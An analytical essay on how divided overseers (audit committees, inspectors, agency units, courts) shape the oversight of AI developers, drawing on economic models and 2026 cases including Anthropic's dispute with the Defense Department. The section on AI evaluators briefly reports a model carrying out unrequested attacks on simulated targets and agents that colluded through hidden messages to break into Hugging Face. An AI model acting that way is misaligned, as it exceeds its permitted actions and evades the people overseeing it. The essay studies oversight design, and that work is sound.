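If each audit has a 70% chance of revealing the truth, a second audit is worth 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1 to the committee that pays for it, slightly more than it costs. If that chance rises to 75%, the second audit is worth only 1.9, less than it costs, so one committee stops auditing. The chance that the committees learn the truth then falls from 91% to 75%. A single overseer would keep both audits because it would count the second audit's value to both committees, 3.75 in total.

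The fall in value depends on one committee reliably auditing and the other reliably leaving the work to it. Gailmard writes that the committees would do even worse if each decided by chance, but that is not true with these numbers. At 0.75, committees deciding by chance would each audit about 98% of the time, and their joint value would be 14.7, more than at 0.70. Fixed roles ensure that an audit happens in the simpler example, where one is enough, but here they remove a second audit that was still worth having.

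Specialised oversight committees may not solve the problem either. In the model, the range of costs that leads to too little auditing also grows when committees care more about the shared benefits of oversight and less about the private ones. Gailmard cites suggestive evidence from the political scientist Joel Aberbach, who found that oversight committees in Congress had less developed information networks than other committees.

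### Evidence from congressional committees

More than 100 congressional committees and subcommittees have overseen the US Department of Homeland Security, although the 9/11 Commission had recommended only one in each chamber. A model that treats Congress as one overseer gives no reason to expect that having so many committees would weaken oversight.

Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, tested whether Congress has more or less influence over an agency when more committees oversee it. They tried to survey every federal executive who ran or administered programmes in 2007 and 2008, when the president was a Republican and Democrats controlled Congress. Of 6,690 executives, 2,225 from 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least part of the survey. The executives rated how much influence various groups had over policy in their agency. Clinton and colleagues subtracted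 the rating for congressional committees from the rating for the White House to get a score from −4 to +4. The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from bands such as 1–2 and 3–4.

Across agencies, moving up one band in the number of committees, for example from 1–2 to 3–4, was associated with a rise of 0.22 in the White House's relative influence, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Across individual executives, the rise was 0.07 to 0.09, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimates control for several other explanations, including the agency's political leaning. The agency comparison also controls for how many policy areas the agency covers and whether its work was on the president's agenda.

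Clinton and colleagues found little sign that Congress had added committees in response to presidential influence. Congressional rules largely fix committees' jurisdictions in the short term, and executives who reported growing White House involvement did not report more committees.

The survey measures perceptions of relative influence during one Congress, so it cannot show that additional committees reduced Congress's absolute influence. It also provides little evidence about whether the cause was free-riding, disagreement or the effort of coordination. For 30 agencies, Clinton and colleagues could estimate how far apart the relevant committees were politically. This spread had no detectable effect and the number of committees still did, but they describe that evidence as speculative. Committees' influence over an agency may also have little to do with how thoroughly they investigate it.

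### Monitors that catch each other's mistakes

Other scholars argue that several monitors are better than one because each can find what the others have missed. According to Clinton and colleagues' summary of this argument, having several monitors works best when they are independent and don't pursue conflicting aims.

The potential benefit of a second auditor is large. If two auditors each find 70% of serious faults and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. If sharing the job made them careless and each found only 45%, the pair would still find about 70%, as many as one careful auditor.

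Shared blind spots reduce this benefit. Suppose the developer has withheld records that any auditor would need to find 20% of the faults. Each auditor finds 87.5% of the other faults, which is still 70% of all faults. Together, they now find only 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) = 79%. A second auditor also adds false alarms. If each wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound models, at least one will do so in almost 10%, assuming these errors are independent.

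Whether several monitors free-ride also depends on how their efforts combine. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) studies two regulators of a firm that can either cut its costs or inflate them for private gain, for example by overpaying a supplier that the firm's owner controls. The regulators can set the firm a cost target and monitor it for evidence of inflated costs. They are more likely to find evidence when both monitor.

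Regulators who do not fully coordinate monitor the firm more than regulators who act together, but they set laxer cost targets. Monitoring discourages the firm from inflating its costs, which in this model makes real savings less burdensome for the firm. Each regulator counts this as an additional benefit of its own monitoring, and in the paper's main example this effect outweighs free-riding. The firm puts less effort into cutting costs than it would under coordinated regulators. Compared with a single regulator, two regulators get less cost inflation if they choose their monitoring separately, but more if they coordinate only their monitoring.

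Caro Burnett and Carrasco contrast this with an earlier model by Khalil and colleagues, in which uncoordinated principals monitor less. They attribute the difference partly to the cost targets, which the earlier model lacks, and partly to how the regulators' efforts combine. In their model, monitoring by one regulator makes the other's monitoring more useful, while in the earlier model one principal's monitoring substitutes for another's.

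Suppose that the audit in the earlier example reveals nothing unless both units contribute, at a cost of 6 each. Neither can then free-ride on the other. It is stable for both to contribute, but also for neither to. A modeller therefore needs to know whether one monitor's findings could replace another's before predicting that overlapping monitors will neglect their work.

### Inspectors who hide what they find

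A monitor may do the checking and still not report the result. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, models a three-level organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In his example, a worker makes parts, and an inspector checks a sample for faulty ones. The principal cannot judge the quality of the parts when paying the worker.

If the principal can observe all payments between the inspector and the worker, she can pay the inspector a fixed wage, so that he has no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the inspector's report. The organisation then works as if she had inspected the parts herself, so a unitary model of the principal and the inspector is exact.

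The worker loses money when the inspector reports faulty parts, so both can gain if the inspector stays silent in return for a hidden favour. In Tirole's extreme case, where the principal has no other evidence of quality, she cannot get any honest information from the inspector and does better not to hire one. If she later observes some sign of quality, she can tie the inspector's pay to it. Tirole also describes a case in which the principal loses nothing, because the inspector doesn't mind risk and bears all the gains and losses from the work. An auditor that paid for all the harm caused by the AI models it approved would come close to this case, but few auditors could afford to.

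The principal can also try to outbid the developer. In a hypothetical case, a licensing agency sends one inspector to the developer. He can hide evidence of a fault but cannot forge it. A reported fault costs the developer $4 million in penalties, so it would spend up to that amount to keep him quiet. A favour is worth less to the inspector than it costs the developer. A comfortable job next year that costs the developer $4 million might be worth only $3 million to him. The agency must therefore pay him at least $3 million for each fault he reports.

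If he finds a fault in 20% of inspections, the expected reward is 0.6 per inspection. Suppose each reported fault lets the agency prevent harm worth 10, and the inspector's basic wage is 1. Without collusion, an inspection is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. After the agency has paid for honesty, it is worth 0.4. (The agency might recover some of the difference by lowering the basic wage, but only if the inspector accepted a riskier income.)

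Now suppose the agency doubles the penalty to 8. The developer will pay twice as much for silence, so the expected reward rises to 1.2 and the inspection is worth −0.2. A unitary model would include the benefits of the higher penalty, such as a stronger reason for the developer to avoid faults, but leave out that the penalty can make inspection too expensive.

Reducing what is at stake in an inspection may therefore help. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that industries can capture the officials who regulate them because those officials know more than the government does. If a decision depends less on what an official reports, firms have less reason to influence the report. A government can achieve this with rigid rules or with contracts that make a firm's profit less sensitive to its costs. Both methods have drawbacks. For example, if an AI licensing rule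 ignored the inspector's findings, a developer would have no reason to get him to hide them, but the agency would also learn nothing useful from him.

An inspector can also agree in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. It finds that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. In the numerical case, suppose that a proper inspection takes effort that the inspector values at 0.1. The developer would give him a favour worth 0.6, which is 20% of 3, for staying away. The agency must then raise its reward for a reported fault from 3 to 3.5, so that he expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from inspecting. The increase would be smaller if inspecting took less effort or found faults more often.

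The direct evidence in Tirole's working paper comes from outside AI and is partly anecdotal. It includes studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen at a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told managers little. The favour an inspector receives need not be money, and may be only an easier working life among people the inspector sees every day. Tirole concludes that long relationships help such coalitions last, which might explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

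### Dividing the evidence

Splitting the inspector's job may reduce the cost of preventing collusion. Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that a government can protect itself against regulatory capture by dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators. Each regulator then has less discretion to abuse, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent.

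In a simplified example, the agency has two sources of evidence about a model: the developer's training records and tests of the finished system. Each independently has a 20% chance of revealing a fault. The penalty is 4 if one source reveals a fault and 5 if both do. As before, a favour is worth three quarters of what it costs the developer.

An inspector who controls both sources can charge the developer 4 or 5 for complete silence. To get him to report honestly, the agency must offer him 3 for reporting one fault and 3.75 for reporting two. The chance of exactly one fault is 32% and the chance of two is 4%, so the expected reward is 0.32 × 3 + 0.04 × 3.75 = 1.11.

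Now suppose each source goes to a different inspector, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding a fault saves the developer 4 if the other inspector has found nothing, but only 1 if the other reports a fault. An inspector who wants the developer to accept his offer in either case can ask for at most 1, which is worth 0.75 to him. The agency therefore needs to pay only 0.75 for each fault reported, for an expected total of 2 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.30.

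The saving depends on the inspectors making cautious offers. Laffont and Martimort likewise say their result holds as long as the agent would accept the side deals whatever its characteristics. In the example, an inspector could instead ask the developer for 4, which it would accept 80% of the time, and report the fault if it refused. To prevent this, the agency would have to offer each inspector 3 again. Its expected cost would then be 1.20, slightly more than with one inspector. The saving would also disappear if the two inspectors shared their findings and made a joint offer.

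Smaller rewards give inspectors less reason to look for faults. With rewards of 0.75, each inspector expects only 0.15 from examining his source. If doing so takes effort worth 0.3 to him, the agency must raise the reward to 1.5. The expected total is then 0.60, still well below 1.11.

*The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* describes a 1996 model by Martimort in which duplicating regulators that a firm might capture could also improve welfare. Tirole's 1993 paper gives a different reason for dividing government. A public enterprise may answer to a lenient spending ministry while its finances are sound but to a stricter finance ministry once it runs a large deficit, which gives it a reason to avoid deficits. An AI agency could similarly let its growth unit supervise a developer until a serious incident and then hand control to its safety unit. However, this would make incidents worse for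 the developer and so increase the bribe it would pay an inspector to hide one.

### Free-riding or collusion

Dividing monitoring can therefore make collusion harder but free-riding easier. In the first audit example, with two units that behaved alike, no audit took place 25% of the time. Assuming that the units never colluded with the developer, a single inspector who always audited would do worse than two units only if he hid more than 25% of his findings, and worse than four units only if he hid more than 40%.

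The comparison changes if the agency can remove free-riding by assigning the work. It could give each inspector his own source of evidence and a fixed set of tests, and require him to file a separate report before seeing anyone else's. The fixed tests would limit free-riding if somebody checked that the inspectors had done them. The saving from dividing the work depends on each inspector being uncertain about what the others have found, and separate reports would preserve that uncertainty.

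Such an arrangement may miss faults that appear only when someone combines several pieces of evidence. It also lets the developer know exactly whom to influence. Rotating the inspectors would make lasting favours harder to arrange, but each new inspector would need time to understand the developer's systems.

### Evaluators of AI models

Advanced AI models already have several monitors, including government institutes, outside evaluators and developers' own safety teams. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent for security weaknesses, while the UK AI Security Institute tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Neither set of tests could replace the other, so each body had little opportunity to free-ride on the other's work. A danger outside both bodies' specialities could still have gone untested.

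Free-riding is more likely when results apply to everyone's concerns. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports on the UK institute's pre-release tests of OpenAI's model. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. Other governments and evaluators can use that figure without paying for the test. If they come to rely on the UK institute for such tests, improvements in its methods could lead them to drop worthwhile checks of their own, as in Gailmard's model.

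Publicity, however, encourages more evaluators to investigate, because each gets credit for its own findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, all published reports on 26 August (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Fortune, August 2026). But three investigations of one famous incident are a poor guide to how many people will repeat a routine test that nobody expects to fail.

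Dividing evidence too finely may hide cooperation among agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An evaluator who could examine only a few agents, or only their final answers, might have missed how widely they had cooperated.

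A developer's safety team usually has the best access to the evidence and the most to lose by reporting it. The developer controls the team's pay, promotions and computing time, so it can reward silence without an explicit deal. Many team members may care deeply about safety, whereas the supervisor in Tirole's model cares only about his income. But an agency that treats the team's report as its own knowledge assumes that their concern for safety will always outweigh the rewards for silence.

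Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could combine a safety team's access with greater independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic had committed to this, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged that his company would match the commitment.

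How well such evaluators guard against collusion will depend on who pays them, who can remove them and how long they stay. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years will learn things that a visiting inspector could not, but they also form the kind of long relationship that Tirole warns about. If the developer decides whether to renew their contract, it can offer each renewal as a favour. A government or an industry fund could pay them instead, and their employer could move them between developers.

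Evaluators embedded in a company may also affect the other monitors. A government institute might cancel an expensive test because the embedded evaluators are already watching, while they might assume that the institute will run it. A written agreement could assign each test to one body and require two bodies to repeat the most important ones independently.

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor and a team of embedded evaluators could check each other's work, much like Laffont and Martimort's separate regulators. But if the developer chose both and gave them the same records,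 they would miss the same problems the developer does, and each would have a reason to be lenient to keep its contract.

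## What a developer can do when its overseers disagree

Even when an agency's units know what a developer is doing, they have to agree on a response. If they cannot, the developer may be able to choose an action that one unit dislikes but cannot reverse without another unit's help. Political scientists study such situations with spatial models, which represent each actor's favourite policy as a point on a line or in a space with several dimensions, and assume that each actor prefers policies closer to that point.

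Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, applied a spatial model to US government agencies. Scholars had disagreed about whether the president, Congress, the law or the agencies themselves determined what agencies did. In the model, any of these answers can be right, depending on which policies each institution prefers and which institutions must agree to a change. Some policies are stable because the institutions with the power to replace them can't agree on a replacement. The set of these policies is called the core. An agency can choose any policy in the core without being reversed, so it has wide discretion when the core is large and none when the core is a single policy.

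### Correction and prior approval

Suppose the licensing agency regulates how much an AI system may do without asking a person, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (anything). The safety unit prefers level 2, the growth unit prefers 7 and the developer prefers 9. All three know each other's preferred levels and care only about how far the actual level is from their own.

If the developer can set the level itself, and the agency can change it only when both units agree, the developer can keep it at 7. The safety unit would prefer a lower level, but the growth unit has what it wants at 7, so it would block the change. The developer could not keep the level at 8, because both units would gain from lowering it to 7, and the safety unit might insist on 6. The core runs from 2 to 7, and the developer picks 7 because that end is closest to the level it prefers.

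A modeller who treated the agency as one overseer might set its preferred level at 4.5, halfway between the units' preferred levels. This minimises the units' combined loss if each unit's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own preferred level. If this single overseer can correct the level freely, the developer ends up with 4.5 whatever it does first.

Suppose the developer needs both units' approval before release, and a refusal by either leaves the level at 0. The developer proposes a level, which the units can only accept or refuse. The safety unit finds 0 and 4 equally bad, since each is two steps from its favourite, so it will approve anything up to 4 if it approves when indifferent. The growth unit would accept much more, but both must approve, so the developer proposes 4. The single overseer, whose favourite is 4.5, finds 0 and 9 equally bad, so it would approve 9,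 the developer's favourite.

| Procedure | Two units that must agree | Single overseer at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts, agency may correct | 7 | 4.5 |
| Developer needs approval first | 4 | 9 |

The same division among an agency's units gives a developer more freedom when the agency corrects choices afterward and less when it must approve them in advance. In both procedures, a unit's veto leaves in place whatever happens when the agency does nothing. Under correction, the developer's choice stands, while under prior approval, the developer may not proceed.

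The direction of the effect is the same whether the single overseer's favourite level is 4.5 or anywhere else between 2 and 7. After release, the overseer would correct the developer to that level, which is at most 7. Before release, it would approve anything up to twice that level, a limit of at least 4. A unitary model would therefore tend to make a divided agency look too strict if the agency relies on recalls, and too lenient if it relies on licences.

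### Changing the assumptions

The gap between 4 and 9 arises partly because the agency can only accept or refuse the application. If it could rewrite the application, a single overseer would grant 4.5 before release as well. Two units would settle between 2 and 4, because both prefer 2 to anything lower and the safety unit would rather have a ban than anything above 4. Dividing the agency would still make approval stricter, but by much less.

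The level that remains in place after a refusal also matters. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that someone who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals can get more when refusal is worse for those who must approve. In the table, the developer starts with an existing permission, and everything else stays the same.

| Level after a refusal | Two units | Single overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
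| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

With two units, the developer does worst when the existing permission is 2, because that is the safety unit's preferred level and the unit will approve nothing else. When the existing permission is 4.5 or higher, the two models give the same result, because neither kind of agency will approve an increase and the developer will not propose a cut. The unitary model is therefore least accurate for new kinds of system, where nothing is yet allowed, and may be accurate for renewals of generous permits.

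If the safety unit could lower the level by itself, and the growth unit could not raise it again, the developer would get 2 instead of 7. Division between the units therefore weakens correction only when they must act together to correct the developer. Even a single overseer would not correct a level of 5.5 if it found correcting the developer as unpleasant as having the level one step further from the one it prefers.

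The model leaves out trades between the units, such as a promise to waive one veto in return for another. It also leaves out uncertainty. For example, a developer that misjudged which value the growth unit prefers might set 7 and find both units willing to lower it.

Adding a third unit with a favourite between 2 and 7 would not change the model's result, because the core depends on how far apart the extreme units are. In Clinton and colleagues' survey of federal executives, however, the number of committees mattered, while the political distance between them had no detectable effect. The survey is a weak test of the model because committees seldom hold a formal veto over corrections. Even so, the number of overseers may matter for reasons the spatial model omits, such as the effort of coordinating them.

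### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic disputed who could limit the military's use of AI. The developer wanted tighter limits than its overseer did, the reverse of the example. The department was also a customer that could grant a contract and end it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In autumn 2025, the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic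 gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

A department spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides were arguing over who had the right to decide, not over anything the department planned to do.

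On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all business with the company, and signed the formal designation on 3 March.

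Civilian agencies obeyed the order within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on its AI platform. The Treasury announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude. A unitary model of the government works well up to this point, because one person gave an order and the agencies carried it out.

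### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. On 26 March, the California court temporarily blocked the first designation and the president's order. The General Services Administration then restored Anthropic to its platform, as Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

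Anthropic now could not win Defense Department contracts, but other agencies of the same government could keep buying from it. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Later rulings confirmed that Anthropic's legal position with the Defense Department differed from its position with other agencies.

| | Title 10 designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
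|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Does the statute require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Court permanently blocks the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors | Department may remove all Anthropic products from its systems |

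The two courts disagreed less about the statutes than the outcomes suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the appeals court did not dispute the California court's reading of Title 10 but held that the Supply Chain Security Act was broader. The appeals court also held that the department could reasonably worry that Claude would refuse to cooperate during a military operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought both statutes required malicious intent.

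The rulings do conflict on free speech. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court attributed the designation to the failure of the contract talks. The firm criticises the ruling and notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

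On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the department had announced its decision first and supplied reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. News coverage up to 3 December had reported no decision on the request.

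### Reported use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and gave only a few dozen organisations access to it. The California court treated several facts about the government's interest as undisputed: Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies and later given government partners access to the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April.

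The best-known claim is that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, was using Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop*, published that month, attributed it to two unnamed sources, one of whom also said the model was in wider use within the department. The department and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

In its order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California mentions that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. But the court attributes all this to news reports, so the order doesn't independently confirm it.

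Officials have said openly that they treat Mythos differently from Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article on a partisan website that quotes CNBC interviews, reports two statements by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. In May, he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. On 20 November, he said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and the department was not using Claude for war activities or for anything else that Anthropic refused to do.

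### What one government could explain

Much of this looks like hard bargaining by one government. A buyer that wanted Claude without restrictions might well threaten both to ban it and to seize it, since either threat could make the seller give way. It might also keep negotiating after carrying out the ban. On 2 March, Michael wrote the memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. A division between units cannot explain this contradiction, because Michael wrote both documents, although the California court saw two separate courses of action within the government.

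A single government could also want to use Mythos while excluding Claude from combat. Anthropic's two restrictions would rarely matter when an agency was scanning its own software for weaknesses. A refusal would do little harm there, but might lead to deaths in a military operation. This explanation fits the appeals court's view of the risk better than the department's original claim that a hostile company might tamper with its models. A government that believed that claim would have had good reason to keep Mythos out of its most sensitive systems.

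The continued use of Claude during the phase-out can also be explained by the time it takes to replace. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September officials expected to finish moving classified work to other suppliers by October. This delay doesn't show that the department was divided, since departments with a single aim also miss deadlines.

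The NSA report is harder to explain this way. The March instructions required every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Mythos Preview was a new product, so the phase-out would not explain why the NSA had started using it. If the sources were right, the simplest explanation is that the NSA put its need for the model above the department's policy. If Hegseth had granted a waiver, the NSA's use would still fit the unitary account, since one principal can make exceptions to its own rules.

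The civilian agencies' reversal is more ambiguous. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on 2 March that his department was ending its use of Anthropic. By mid-April, according to Axios, he and the White House chief of staff were discussing government use of Mythos with Amodei. A unified government could have changed course because Mythos made Anthropic more valuable to it. But between the two dates the California court had also blocked the president's order, so each agency could again decide for itself. Axios also reported that some officials wanted the dispute to end so they could use Anthropic's tools, while some in the Defense Department still insisted that the company could not be trusted. This is direct evidence of different aims, but the officials are unnamed.

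In court, the administration continued to present only the department's position. It defended the blacklisting before the appeals court on 19 May while looking for ways to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. One of its lawyers argued that Anthropic might add new restrictions later, a concern that would also apply to Mythos.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders in collaboration with the government, along with a public model called Fable 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department added its own policy, barring foreign nationals from using either model, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, and Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June. The ban might reflect new information that reached the whole government at once, or Commerce might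 not have been involved in the release, and the dates alone don't show which.

### How the split changed Anthropic's position

The spatial model with two vetoes does not describe this case well. The Defense Department could stop buying Claude without anyone else's agreement, and other agencies were equally free to resume once the court had blocked the president's order. Anthropic could therefore keep its restrictions, lose the customer that objected most and sell to the others, without having to find one set of terms that every agency would tolerate.

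The cost of holding out therefore depended on how far the government could act as a single body. The agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year. That is 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate Anthropic reported in February, and about 0.2% of the $47 billion rate it reported in May. The wider ban also threatened Anthropic's sales to military contractors and other agencies. The company told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that all the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

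A unitary model that assumed the full penalty would overstate the pressure on Anthropic after March. Some pressure remained, because the designation that the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend in April and upheld in September kept Claude out of contractors' work for the department. The split cannot explain why Anthropic refused in the first place, because it refused on 26 February, when the threat still came from the whole government and no court had ruled. Anthropic may have expected to win in court, but it also said that giving up the two restrictions would betray its founding purpose.

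### Divided enforcement in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides enforcement by subject and by country. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. National authorities oversee most of the systems that other companies build on those models, such as a tool for sorting job applications. When one company provides both the model and the system, the Act as adopted lets the AI Office supervise the system too. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

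A national authority that finds a system in breach of the Act can restrict it provisionally in its own country if the company does not fix the problem. It does not need the agreement of the other countries first. A developer that sells the same assistant throughout the EU may therefore have to satisfy the strictest authority or lose that country's market, at least for a time. In the licensing example, the need for two signatures weakened correction. Here, the division strengthens it, because one authority can act alone. (It can enforce only what the Act requires, so it cannot simply impose its favourite level of autonomy.)

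The Act also provides a way to end disagreements. After a country notifies the others of a restriction, they and the Commission normally have three months to object. If one of them does, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notification whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every member state must take appropriate measures against the system. If not, the first country must withdraw its restriction. A model with one European overseer could therefore predict the final outcome well but be wrong about the first six months. In the American dispute, the president tried to impose one policy on every agency and a court stopped him. The courts then reviewed whether each designation was lawful, so the agencies could keep treating the same developer differently.

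## How divisions inside a developer reach the deployed system

Unlike the agencies that treated Anthropic differently, a developer's teams rarely have legal powers of their own, because the company can reorganise or dissolve them. Their disagreements can still affect an AI system, since different teams decide what to reward in training, which faults to test for and what instructions the system receives.

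### The firm as a coalition

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who start with different goals and bargain over what the firm will pursue. In return for cooperating, some members accept money or status and others a commitment on policy. Budgets and precedents keep these bargains in place, so the members don't have to renegotiate everything each year.

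On this view, firms resolve their conflicts only partly. They set a separate minimum for each goal, such as a level of sales and a level of stock, without deciding how to trade one off against another. Each department works on its own problem. Firms may also attend to conflicting goals at different times. In Cyert and March's example, a firm pressed both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers may do first one and then the other.

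A fixed minimum requirement can fit the unitary model, because a utility function can assign a very low value to everything below the minimum. A developer that attends to its units' goals in turn is harder to fit, because it is in effect changing the weights on those goals from month to month.

OpenAI made a policy commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after both leaders had left, according to Dataconomy. Leike was justifying his resignation, so his account is partisan, but it fits a bargain that the team could not enforce.

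### Where units affect an AI system

| Point of influence | What a unit can change | How a division can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets | Which answers training rewards, and how strongly | The system may combine habits that different teams rewarded |
| Evaluation | Which faults the company looks for | A fault that no team's tests cover may go unnoticed |
| Release decision | Whether users get the model, and with what limits | A team's warning may be a veto or only advice |
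| System prompt | The standing instructions that precede every conversation | One person may be able to change the system's behaviour overnight |
| Later changes | Updates, new restrictions and withdrawal | A team that lost the argument before release may win it afterwards |

A team's influence depends partly on how quickly it can change the system. Changing what a model has learned requires further training, but a new system prompt takes effect as soon as someone installs it. A team with little say over training could therefore have a large effect through the prompt.

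Release also involves more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for release to customers. A safety team that can stop only the release to customers has no control over how the company's own engineers use the model before then.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board turned out to have much less power than the rules gave it. The nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, by majority vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman. OpenAI's announcement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two directors were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day.

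The employees had no vote either, but they could leave. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

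A model that treated either the board or Altman as OpenAI's single principal would have failed to predict the outcome, because the board removed Altman but could not keep him out. By the end, a decision effectively required the consent of the staff, whose threat of mass resignation was credible because of Microsoft's offer to hire them. OpenAI kept selling the same models throughout, so the dispute affected deployed systems mainly by changing who would decide about later ones.

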